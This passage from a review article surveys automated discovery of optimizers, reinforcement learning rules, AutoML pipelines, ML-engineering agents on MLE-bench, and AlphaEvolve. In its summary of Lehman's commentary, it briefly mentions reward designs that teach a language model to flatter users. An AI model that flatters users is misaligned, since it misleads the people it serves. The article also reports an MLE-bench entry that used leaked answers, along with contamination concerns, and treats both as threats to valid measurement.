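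VeLO did better on held-out data than the paper's negative conclusions suggest, scoring 0.71 for speed against 0.49 for the best conventional optimizer. Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO benefited from fitting the training data less closely on tasks prone to overfitting. A user who cares about performance on new data might not mind the reason, but might also get a better result by tuning a conventional optimizer. The study undermines the argument for the large investment in VeLO, which depended on it working well on almost any task, though it does not show that VeLO is useless.

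A researcher at the Canadian institute Mila entered two versions of another learned optimizer in AlgoPerf. They came fourth and fifth of six in the contest without tuning, and took around 2.6 times as long as the baseline. Lion has a practical advantage over all such networks because anyone can read, understand and copy its few lines.

### Optimizers from language models

Recent searches use language models to propose changes, and they tend to start from Muon instead of AdamW. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), an AI agent modified Muon one variable at a time while training a model with 124 million weights. It found that normalizing the momentum matrix before orthogonalizing it helped, as did adding weight decay. Together, the two changes improved on Muon by about 5% and on AdamW by about 8%. Wen and colleagues had already found weight decay essential for every optimizer they tested.

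*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four language-model agents. One suggests hypotheses, one turns them into short programs, one compiles and tests the programs, and one reviews the results. The agents write in a restricted language. Its human designers included Muon's central operation, which Lion's search space lacked, as a ready-made building block. The best result, RS-MR, scales each row of the momentum matrix before applying that operation. It then weakens the update in blocks of weights where the momentum and the latest gradient point in different directions. Both projects arrived at some form of normalization before Muon's main step. This is mild evidence that the idea is sound, although language models trained on the same papers may well suggest the same things.

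On a model with 1.1 billion weights, RS-MR's error was 0.57% lower than Muon's and was lower at every checkpoint. RS-MR needed almost no extra memory.

In the same comparison, Lion did worse than AdamW, and AdamW's error was about 12% higher than Muon's. That gap is suspiciously large, because *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports losses only about 2% higher for AdamW than for Muon, though on a different model. AdamW and Lion may have had poor settings in the RS-MR comparison, so the comparison is weak evidence against Lion.

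RS-MR's small lead over Muon is also provisional. The model trained on 3.15 billion tokens, about six per weight outside its vocabulary tables, compared with the usual guideline of about 20. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers' rankings can change late in training, and Li and colleagues say RS-MR still needs tests on larger models and longer runs.

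## Discovered reinforcement learning rules

An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights, but the error those gradients should reduce has to be defined separately. This is easy in image classification, because each training image comes with a correct label. In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a neural network, acts in an environment such as a video game and receives rewards instead of correct labels. The learning rule uses those rewards to determine which actions the agent should take more often.

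Most rules rely on a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given situation. A discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate for one situation using the estimate for the next. Suppose the agent values its current position at 5, takes a step, receives a reward of 1 and values the new position at 6. If γ is 0.9, the target for the old position is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the rule raises its estimate from 5 towards 6.4. Researchers call this bootstrapping, and it lets the agent learn before a game ends.

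DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2013 for playing Atari games, does this for each action separately. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and training reduces this loss:

loss = δ², where δ = Q(s, a) − (r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, Q′ is an older copy of the network, and "max" picks the best next action a′.

### Evolving a loss function

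Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used regularized evolution to search for formulas like this one. Each candidate was a graph of up to 20 operations that computed a loss from the state, action, reward, next state and discount factor. The operations ranged from addition, maximum and logarithm to whole neural networks, so the search started with much richer parts than AutoML-Zero's. The researchers fixed everything else, including how the agent stores past experience and how it picks actions.

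The evaluator trained an agent with each candidate loss on a few small tasks and averaged its reward over all of training, which favoured losses that helped agents learn quickly. A candidate moved on to harder tasks only if its agent first learned to balance a pole on a cart. A search used 300 processors for about three days and evaluated around 20,000 programs. That is roughly one processor-hour per program, far more than AutoML-Zero's tiny programs needed.

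Evolution started from random programs and rediscovered the DQN loss when the training tasks were pole balancing and a lunar landing game. With pole balancing alone, it found the same formula without the discount factor γ, so the choice of training tasks affected the result. The setup also made the rediscovery easier, because the available operations included taking the maximum of a list, γ was one of the inputs, and the agent already treated the network's outputs as action values when choosing actions.

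A warm start from DQN raised the final training score by 40% and led to two new losses. The simpler one, DQNReg, is:

loss = δ² + 0.1 · Q(s, a)

The extra term pushes the estimates down, which is useful because DQN tends to overestimate. For example, if two actions are both worth 5 and the network's noisy estimates are 4 and 6, the maximum is 6. For a fixed target, the new loss is lowest when 2δ + 0.1 = 0, so Q settles 0.05 below the target. But the targets contain estimates that are also too low, so the shortfalls add up and can reach 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 if γ is 0.99. Co-Reyes and colleagues observed that DQNReg's estimates stay well below the true values. This does little harm if all the actions shift by similar amounts, because the agent only needs to rank them correctly.

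The other loss, DQNClipped, usually behaves like DQN. But when an estimate exceeds its target by less than 1, DQNClipped can push the estimate down with constant force, whereas DQN's push weakens as the error shrinks. This happens mostly early in training, when overestimation is worst.

On the small tasks, DQNReg matched or beat DQN and Double DQN, a human-designed remedy for overestimation, almost everywhere. That includes tasks the search had not used. The team then tried it on four Atari games, where agents learn from images:

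| Game | DQNReg | PPO | Double DQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 65,516 | 35,466 | 44,127 | 39,544 |
| Asteroids | 2,390 | 2,098 | 735 | 1,365 |
| Boxing | 100 | 95 | 92 | 88 |
| Bowling | 81 | 40 | 68 | 50 |

A loss chosen on toy tasks did impressively well on images, but these results fall well short of establishing a benchmark record. The usual benchmark has 57 games, the scores for the human-designed rules came from older papers, and the comparison left out Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN.

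DQNReg is also a very small change to DQN. It adds two operations, a multiplication by a tenth and an addition, and the researchers had included "multiply by a tenth" in the list of operations the search could use. The best programs in that experiment all had the form δ² + k·Q, and Co-Reyes and colleagues suggest that k may need tuning for each environment. They also note that both losses resemble methods that people had recently proposed. As with Lion, the search found a useful modification of a good human design.

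### A neural network as the learning rule

A DeepMind team had already tried replacing the formula with a neural network in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020). Their rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is an LSTM that processes 20 steps of an agent's experience in reverse order, so later events can affect how it treats earlier actions. For each step it receives the reward, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action and the agent's predictions before and after the step. It then outputs one number that raises or lowers the probability of that action, and a target for the agent's predictions.

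The predictions are a list of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. In earlier work on learned rules, people had specified what the agent should predict, usually the value. LPG had to learn both what to predict and how to use the predictions.

The team trained LPG with meta-gradients, which measure how a small change to the learning rule would affect an agent that learns from it. Suppose the rule has one adjustable number η and changes an agent's weight from θ to θ′ = θ + η·g. If J(θ′) is the reward that the updated agent earns, the chain rule gives:

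dJ/dη = J′(θ′) · g

So η goes up if a slightly larger step would have earned more reward, and down if it would have earned less. LPG adjusts all the weights of the LSTM in the same way, tracing their effects through five consecutive updates and averaging over 960 agents that learn in parallel. The method requires a rule that can change by tiny amounts, so it works on a network's weights but not on a program's instructions.

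The training environments were 15 toy worlds. Some were small grids with objects to collect, and others were chains of choices in which the first choice determined the final reward. Training took about 24 hours on 16 TPU cores. LPG outperformed A2C, a standard human-designed rule, on most of the toy worlds. On the 57 Atari games, agents trained with LPG beat human players at 14, but A2C was still better overall. The team had used two of those games to choose the final version of LPG and its settings, so the Atari test was not fully independent of LPG's development.

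LPG also rediscovered the value function. Oh and colleagues trained a small network to recover the true values from LPG's 30 predictions, and it did almost as well as temporal-difference learning. The network could also recover values for smaller discount factors, which it could not do from a single conventional estimate. A version of LPG that used an ordinary value function performed worse, so learning what to predict did help. But LPG still relied on human-designed parts, since training became unstable when the researchers removed any of several stabilizing features they had designed, and A2C, itself a human-designed algorithm, computed the meta-gradients.

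### DiscoRL

Much of the same team later scaled this approach up enormously. In *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described DiscoRL, in which a neural network called the meta-network produces the targets that agents learn from. One round of its training goes like this:

1. Hundreds of agents act in their own environments and make predictions, some of which have no assigned meaning.
2. The meta-network receives the agents' actions, rewards and predictions. It outputs targets, which are new action probabilities and new predictions.
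3. Each agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The computer estimates how much reward the updated agents earn, and calculates the meta-gradient by working backwards through their updates.
5. It adjusts the meta-network, and the next round begins.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it. Over time, the agents' predictions come to anticipate events such as large rewards. DiscoRL still relies partly on human concepts, since each agent also maintains an ordinary estimate of action values.

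The first version, Disco57, learned from the 57 Atari games. It scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules, according to a reader's summary of the article, *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1.

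That is a record on a standard benchmark, but Disco57 was discovered using about 600 million steps of experience in each of the same games, although its new agents started from scratch. This unusual advantage is less unfair than it sounds, because human researchers had also spent years choosing and tuning their rules on Atari. Still, the results on other environments are better evidence that the rule is general.

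Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 without further training on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They also tested it on Crafter, a survival game, and NetHack, a very hard dungeon game. They report results that beat or were competitive with the state of the art across their benchmarks. "Competitive" is a vague term, so this is a weaker claim than beating the state of the art on every benchmark. But a rule that relied on tricks specific to Atari would have done badly in environments with such different observations and actions.

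A second version, Disco103, learned from the ProcGen and DMLab-30 environments as well as Atari, and performed better on environments it had not seen. LPG's Atari results had likewise improved as the team added toy worlds. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to improve learned rules by spending more, although people still have to supply the environments.

Training Disco103 took 2,048 TPUv3 cores and 60 hours. With two cores to a chip, that is 2,560 chip-days, somewhat less than the Lion search used on older chips. It is also about 320 times as many core-hours as LPG used. This is a lot of compute for one learning rule, but the rule only has to be trained once, and DeepMind has released the finished network for anyone to use.

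DiscoRL is therefore the strongest result so far for automated discovery of learning methods, but only if "discovery" includes training a network. It is not program search in the strict sense, because its rule is a trained network, not a program assembled from primitive operations. Like VeLO, and unlike Lion, the meta-network has no readable code, so finding out how it works takes further experiments.

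In a *Nature* commentary on DiscoRL, Lehman attributes much of its success to a search space that is broad enough to contain new rules but smooth enough for meta-gradients to find them. People designed that space, and he thinks expanding it to include a radically different conception of reinforcement learning would take new human insight. He also doubts that a long series of small improvements can lead to unlimited innovation. And some of the hardest problems lie outside the learning rule, such as designing rewards that don't teach a language model to flatter its users. The objection about human-designed search spaces applies to every search in this field. The doubt about small improvements is more speculative, since such improvements took DiscoRL from a random network to a record.

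### Outside tests of the released rule

Two independent researchers have since tested Disco103 on small tasks. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, rewrote it in different software and checked that the two versions gave nearly identical outputs. Disco103's ranking depended on the task. It scored 0.94 to DQN's 0.77 in a continuous game of catching a bouncing ball, but 0.73 to DQN's 0.96 on a tracking task.

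Luo also found that the meta-network's memory, which builds up over an agent's training, helps Disco103 handle rewards of very different sizes. An overall score would not reveal this. With the memory, Disco103 learned a simple catching game well whether the rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than normal. When Luo kept resetting the memory to zero, learning no longer worked with the smaller rewards.

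Another of Luo's experiments shows how a difference in the amount of stored experience can distort a comparison. Luo reversed the controls of the catching game partway through training. When both agents had the same amount of storage, DQN recovered slightly faster than Disco103. Disco103 had seemed to recover much faster when DQN was storing more experience from before the reversal, which was now misleading.

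Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared Disco103 with DQN on six human-designed tasks:

| Task (higher is better) | DQN | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 |
| Lunar Lander | 188 | 94 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 |
| Q*bert | 409 | 874 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 |

DQN, which is more than a decade old, won four of the six. However, these agents were small networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million steps. DeepMind's agents were much larger and trained for up to 200 million. Gaspard's and Luo's tests suggest that DiscoRL is not a safe default for small problems, but they don't contradict the Atari record.

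In his main experiment, Gaspard tried to do without human-designed games by training a new meta-network on 16 random neural networks that served as games. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested, including the six above. It lost to DQN on most of the random games and on all six human-designed ones. The experiment consisted of one training run with a tiny fraction of the training experience DeepMind used, so it shows only that training on random games can improve a rule.

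### Comparing ways to find a rule

Most of these projects compare what they discover with human designs, and few compare methods of discovery. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They produced each of several learned components, including LPG, two kinds of optimizer and a replacement for part of PPO, in different ways. They trained a network directly, by meta-gradients or by evolving its weights, trained a second network to imitate the first, fitted a readable formula to the first network's outputs, or asked a language model for code.

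The language model found effective rules after very few trials, but only when it had a good human-designed rule to start from. Training a second network to imitate the first sometimes improved performance without any further experience in the environment. Readable formulas worked poorly for rules with many inputs or a memory. DiscoRL has both, so it would probably be hard to reduce to a few lines of code.

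Goldie and colleagues left out direct evolution of programs, the method that produced DQNReg, because it needs too many trials. A language-model search typically evaluates tens of candidates, while a single Lion search tested around 30,000. Leaving it out is sensible when each trial means training an agent, but this leaves open whether evolution would find better rules given enough compute.

### The rules that train language models

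Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training language models. The "action" is writing the next token, and the reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) traces the main rules from REINFORCE through PPO to GRPO and its many variants. People designed all three. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published PPO in 2017, and Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024.

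PPO compares the reward with a learned value estimate and limits how far each update can change the model. If an update has already made a good answer much more likely, a mechanism called clipping stops it from going further. GRPO keeps the clipping but drops the value network, as *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) explains. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO scores each one against the group:

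advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO's designers thus removed the value function that LPG had rediscovered.

No leading language model is publicly known to have been trained with DiscoRL or any other rule in this section, although companies disclose little about their best models. One likely reason is that DiscoRL was discovered using agents that learn games from scratch and choose from a small set of actions. A language model has already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, and it chooses among many thousands of tokens.

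Researchers have begun to search for reinforcement learning rules for training language models, and they use language models to write the candidates. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the design of these rules as still "a costly manual process". Their system started from GRPO, tested 64 algorithms on a model with 1.5 billion weights and raised a weighted average of six mathematics scores from 47.8 to 52.5. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) also uses language models to write candidate rules, but for game-playing agents.

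About 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained came from one small test, the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The number of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 8 (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%). On two of the other five tests, the new rule did very slightly worse than GRPO. The system had also used the same weighted average to guide its search, so some of the improvement is probably luck. Measuring the real gain would take fresh problems, repeated training runs and a GRPO baseline tuned equally carefully.

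## Automated model building against human data scientists

Most people who use machine learning choose and combine existing methods rather than design new optimizers or learning rules. They have a table of data, such as a bank's records of past loans, and want to predict one column from the others. To do this, they fill in missing values, pick a model and set its hyperparameters. Practitioners call the sequence of steps from raw data to predictions a pipeline. Automated pipeline building offers the most direct comparisons with people, because data scientists compete at this work in public.

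### Three ways to build a pipeline

TPOT, which Randal Olson and Jason Moore introduced in 2016, applies genetic programming to pipelines. Each candidate is a tree whose branches prepare the data in different ways and feed the results into a model. For example, one branch might rescale the columns while another compresses them, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data) takes both outputs. TPOT selects for accuracy and for fewer steps, since a long pipeline can fit the quirks of the data used for scoring. Most parts come from scikit-learn, a standard library of human-written methods. Many randomly assembled pipelines are invalid, and the time spent on them is wasted.

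auto-sklearn, released in 2015, uses the same library but chooses its candidates more carefully:

1. It measures 38 properties of the new table, finds the 25 most similar of 208 earlier data sets, and starts with the pipelines that worked best on those.
2. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that predicts how well untested pipelines would score. It then tries one that has a high predicted score or a very uncertain one. This is Bayesian optimization.
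3. At the end, it combines pipelines it has already trained into an ensemble, repeatedly adding whichever one most improves the combined score.

AutoGluon, described in *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020), does almost no searching. It trains a fixed list of six kinds of model, including neural networks and boosted trees, with default settings. It then stacks them, meaning a second layer of models learns from both the original data and the first layer's predictions. If a table has 20 columns and the six models each predict one number, every second-layer model gets 26 inputs. AutoGluon combines the second layer's outputs with the same kind of ensemble auto-sklearn uses.

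Stacking can go wrong because a model looks too accurate on the rows it trained on, so the second layer would give its predictions too much weight. AutoGluon avoids this by splitting the rows into several parts and, for each part, training a copy of every model on the other parts. Each row's prediction then comes from a copy that was not trained on it. If time remains, AutoGluon repeats the process with new splits and averages the results.

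### The AutoML Benchmark

*AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022) compared nine systems on 71 classification tasks and 33 regression tasks (predicting a number). Each system had one or four hours on an ordinary eight-core server. The strongest baseline was a random forest with one tuned setting, the number of columns each split in a tree may consider. It was meant to imitate a person's typical first attempt.

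AutoGluon had the best average rank in almost every setting and TPOT had the worst. Every system except TPOT ranked above the tuned random forest. But AutoGluon's lead over the runner-up was usually not statistically significant, and most of the other systems were close together. A system that crashed got the score of a predictor that ignores its inputs, so unreliability also hurt a system's rank.

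A random forest with one tuned setting is a weak stand-in for human work, so these results don't show that the systems match an expert. There is better evidence that practitioners use them. Gijsbers and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 69% of 307 practitioners used automated model selection and tuning at least partly.

### Why stacking rivalled heavier search

AutoGluon's developers removed four of its features one after another and compared the five versions. The average rank worsened from 1.9 for the full system to 2.1 without repeated splits, 2.9 without stacking as well, 3.9 when they also trained only one copy of each model, and 4.2 when they also dropped the neural network. The version without stacking usually could not beat the full system, even with four hours to the full system's one.

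Combining models helps because their mistakes partly cancel. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. Models trained on the same table share many of their errors, so the real gain is smaller, and it helps to include different kinds of models. A search for the single best pipeline gives up this gain. The winning pipeline's score may also be partly due to luck, and this risk grows with the number of candidates.

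More search time did not reliably improve results. In the tests by Erickson and colleagues, auto-sklearn did better with one hour than with four on 12 of 29 data sets, while AutoGluon did so on only 5 of 38. Gijsbers and colleagues also found that extra time made little difference, and they suspect that the search spaces were the limit. A search that cannot build a stack of models cannot reach the best accuracy when that requires one. They caution that their benchmark cannot isolate the cause because it compares whole systems. But the system that searched least did best, which suggests that the human-written models and their default settings already provided most of what a search could achieve.

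### Against Kaggle competitors

Kaggle is a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a given dataset, often for prize money. AutoGluon's developers ran six automated model-building systems on 11 of its past competitions, with a four-hour limit each, and Kaggle's server scored the predictions against secret answers. On the seven competitions that every system completed, AutoGluon beat 70% of the human teams on average. Google's commercial system beat 63%, auto-sklearn 48% and TPOT 47%.

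The two older systems were therefore about as good as the median team, but that is a weak standard because Kaggle's rankings include test entries that nobody took seriously and many entries that do not beat a simple baseline. An earlier comparison by Marc-André Zöller and Marco Huber concluded that people still found better solutions than the automated systems it examined.

AutoGluon's best result was in a competition to classify products for the Otto Group, a German retailer. Without any human adjustments, it would have placed 42nd of 3,505 teams after four hours and 23rd after 24 hours. But Erickson and colleagues cite the winners of that competition among the precedents for stacking models in several layers. AutoGluon also used two libraries for boosted trees that came out after the competition ended. It turned the best competitors' methods into a tool that anyone can run, which is very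 useful, but people had invented those methods.

### TabPFN and the current ranking

TabPFN, a newer approach, is a transformer that its designers trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. It reads the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table together and outputs its predictions in one pass, without a search or any change to its weights. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 was aimed at tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, according to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*. One of its creators, Frank Hutter, had also helped create auto-sklearn. People designed the network and the artificial tables, but training determined how the network learns from a new table. In this respect it resembles DiscoRL, although TabPFN's designers did not need an automated search for a learning rule.

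The main comparison today is TabArena, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. *TabArena* (2025) describes the first version, with 16 models, 51 data sets chosen from 1,053, and about 25 million training runs. The benchmark ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which the difference between two methods' ratings gives the expected share of wins.

In November 2025, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported that a single pass of TabPFN beat AutoGluon running for four hours at classification on the smaller tables. TabPFN had to be tuned to beat AutoGluon at regression. By September 2026, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) rated the newest version 130 Elo points above AutoGluon's strongest setting, which means it should win about 68% of their head-to-head comparisons. It also took a fifth of the time. Every method in the top ten of the TabArena benchmark was then either a pretrained network used with its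 default settings or a highly optimized AutoML system.

These are the developers' own figures. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, a separate test on 19 data sets, ranked two rivals, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, above TabPFN-3.5. The choice of data sets affects which model leads. But boosted trees and logistic regression took the bottom four places, so this test also favours the newer models over the older methods.

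AutoGluon has responded by adding such networks to its ensemble, which by version 1.5 included the 2025 TabPFN.

### Language-model agents and MLE-bench

Agents based on language models can build a wider range of pipelines than earlier systems because they write the whole pipeline as code. They can use any method they know and can work on images, text or sound as well as tables. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* to test such agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. They started from 5,673 completed competitions and kept those that were relevant to modern work and that they could grade themselves. They estimate that, not counting training time, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the 75 and would need more than ten hours for 15.

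The agent gets the competition's description and data and has 24 hours to submit predictions. It can check that its file is valid, but it does not see its score. The software then compares the score with the final human ranking and awards the medal that score would have earned. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, bronze goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 5% and gold to roughly the top ten places plus one for every 500 teams. AutoGluon's 23rd place would have earned silver. In a competition with fewer than 100 teams, bronze goes to the top 40% and is much easier to earn.

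At first, the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a program that has the model draft solutions and keep improving the promising ones. With GPT-4o instead, the rate was 8.7%. Agents often failed to submit a valid file, and some overloaded the machine's memory.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, compiled the published results, including those of the ML-Master and AIBuildAI systems, and added a record of their own:

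| System | Language model | Date | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 | 16.9% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | June 2025 | 12 | 29.3% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | 24 | 56.4% |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 12 | 65.3% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | August 2026 | 24 | 70.2% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 24 | 70.7% |
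| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 24 | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 48 | 76.0% |

Before it starts optimizing, Pro² Agent lists the problems that seem to limit performance and tests possible fixes one at a time. Its scores correspond to 57 medals in 48 hours and 53 in 24 hours, each from a single run. It won medals in more competitions than MLEvolve but gold in only 25.3%, while MLEvolve won gold in 34.7% with a quarter of the time.

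The systems also differ in their language models and hardware, so the table is a poor guide to which search procedure is best. An earlier MLEvolve entry scored 61.3% with Gemini 3 Pro, so part of its later score probably came from the newer model. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) treats differences of less than five points on the 22 easiest competitions as noise, so the three systems at about 70% are effectively tied.

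MLEvolve also had direct help from its developers, who wrote a small knowledge base of suitable models for each type of task, drawing on open-source code and competition sites. Its memory consists of this knowledge base and a record of its own earlier attempts. Without that memory, its medal rate on the easiest competitions fell from 82% to 68%. The main comparison in *MLEvolve* does not separate the effects of the two parts.

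Repeated attempts now seem to help much less than they once did. GPT-4o's medal rate roughly doubled when it had six attempts at each competition. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that its system averaged a medal rate of about 70% over three runs, but won a medal at least once in only 72% of competitions. It failed all three times in the other 21 competitions, so luck explains few of its remaining failures.

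### Leaks and contamination

A system called Disarray had the highest score on the official ranking in April 2026, at 77.8%, but the ranking marks this entry as having used leaked answers. OpenAI's project page, *MLE-Bench*, identifies four competitions whose files give away the answers. In one, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, and a field in the data names the person who gave the pizza. These four competitions are worth 5.3 percentage points, enough to change the order of the leading systems. OpenAI postponed fixing the files to avoid invalidating earlier scores.

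Contamination is harder to detect. The competitions are public, so a language model may have been trained on the winning solutions. *AutoMind* (2025) notes that most of the competitions date from before 2023 and some from 2018 or earlier. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of contamination in GPT-4o and found that it did no better on competitions it was more familiar with. Disguising the competition descriptions barely changed its medal rate, which went from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is good evidence about GPT-4o, but newer models have trained on more data and may have memorized more.

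*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared a newer agent's code with 1,350 human solutions and found no suspicious match among 924,750 pairs. The agent's developers also argue that a model with a memorized solution should be able to write it down at once, whereas their agent needed repeated feedback. Both points are evidence against copying, but they don't rule out that the model remembers which approach won, which may be the most valuable thing to know. The general trend is also worrying, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which covered 20 benchmarks, found base models (models that have had only the first stage of training) that could reproduce whole test questions and their answers.

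Even an agent that remembers nothing may benefit from contamination in the components it uses. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new test set from the public training data. *CoMind* (2025) points out that a pretrained model an agent downloads may have been trained on those same rows. Developers can also unintentionally fit a system to the benchmark. In the project described in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the developers saw the grades between rounds of development and used them to guide the next changes.

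### What a medal is worth

Live competitions avoid most of these problems, because the answers are still secret and nobody has published the winning solution. CoMind's developers submitted its predictions to eight live competitions and received real ranks. None of the scores in the table comes from a live competition.

An agent entering a closed competition also has the advantage of models and libraries that did not exist when people competed, and its score often comes from a different test set. But the agent has a day or two, while people often had weeks or months. Medals can also be a misleading measure of progress. Of the 17 competitions used in *MLE-World* (2026), one with a small leaderboard accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals, and nine produced no medals.

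Even after these allowances, the rise from 17% to over 70% is too large to explain by leaks or luck. Agents can now do competent machine learning engineering on a wide range of well-defined problems, often at the level of a good competitor. But Kaggle's organizers choose the problem, clean the data and set the measure of success beforehand, and Chan and colleagues note that this work is often part of real AI research. Competitors also rarely need a new learning method, so a medal is weak evidence that an agent could invent one.

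PostTrainBench is closer to the work of an AI company. An agent receives a base language model and has to improve its performance in areas such as mathematics, coding or medical dialogue. In the comparison by Chen, Peng and colleagues, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, averaged 41.8, and Pro² Agent averaged 30.7. The versions trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1. Part of this gap reflects a difference in resources, since the agents had only 10 or 24 hours on a single GPU. An agent running GPT-5.6 beat the developers' version, 94.4 to 85.0, on one of the seven tests, which measures how well a model calls software functions.

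## Program search guided by language models

Language-model-guided search replaces random mutation with a language model that reads a program and its score, then writes a changed version for the evaluator to test. The agents that win medals on past Kaggle competitions also use a language model to write their code.

Most random mutations to a program are useless. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human code, so its edits usually make sense, and one edit can change many lines together. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) shows an example in which the model edits an image classifier. In one step, it makes the network deeper and replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW, adding a comment that AdamW generally works better with weight decay. AutoML-Zero would have had to build that change from separate instructions.

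A language model's knowledge of human designs makes the search more efficient, but also makes it harder to tell how much of a result to credit to the search. Even a search that begins with an empty program draws on the human designs the model has already learned. Rediscovering a known method therefore proves little, since the model may be reproducing it from its training data.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

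*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, an evolutionary search in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores them. FunSearch improved on the best known results for several mathematical problems. It evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, which rules out training a sizeable neural network.

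AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can change hundreds of lines in any programming language. It uses stronger models, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend hours on each evaluation, running on many chips at once. Before it starts, a person has to write the evaluator and supply a complete initial program, with markers around the parts that may change. The program can be very crude. Each cycle then goes like this:

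1. The software draws a parent program from its database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, a description of the problem and any background material that the user has added.
3. A language model writes an edit, giving the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. In the 2025 work, a fast version of Gemini wrote many of the edits and a stronger, slower version contributed occasional better ones.
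4. The software applies the edit and runs the evaluator, beginning with small tests so that bad candidates fail early.
5. The new program enters the database with its scores.

Regularized evolution discards its oldest programs. AlphaEvolve's database instead keeps good programs of different kinds and divides them into partly separate populations, so that the search doesn't narrow to variants of one early success.

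AlphaEvolve's best-known result came from improving an optimization procedure. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of the usual 8. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for such algorithms by gradient descent, and changed its optimizer, starting values and loss function over 15 successive edits. The improved program found an algorithm with 48 multiplications that works for complex numbers. It also improved the best known results for 13 other matrix sizes. Some of the edits were familiar techniques, such as switching to AdamW and adding noise to the gradients, but the resulting algorithms were new, and anyone can check them exactly.

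### Results inside Google

The result most relevant to AI development concerns a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It cuts each matrix into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrix and details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the block size, and the evaluator timed each candidate rule on real chips. The team used half of the matrix shapes collected from real users for the search and the other half for testing.

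The resulting rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule written by Google's experts did, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so these figures imply that the kernel took up around 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel could not have saved more than that. The search also saved engineering time. Novikov and colleagues write that such work used to take several months and now takes days, although Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published with the paper, gives the earlier duration as weeks.

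Another search looked for a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The winning formula gives each available machine a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

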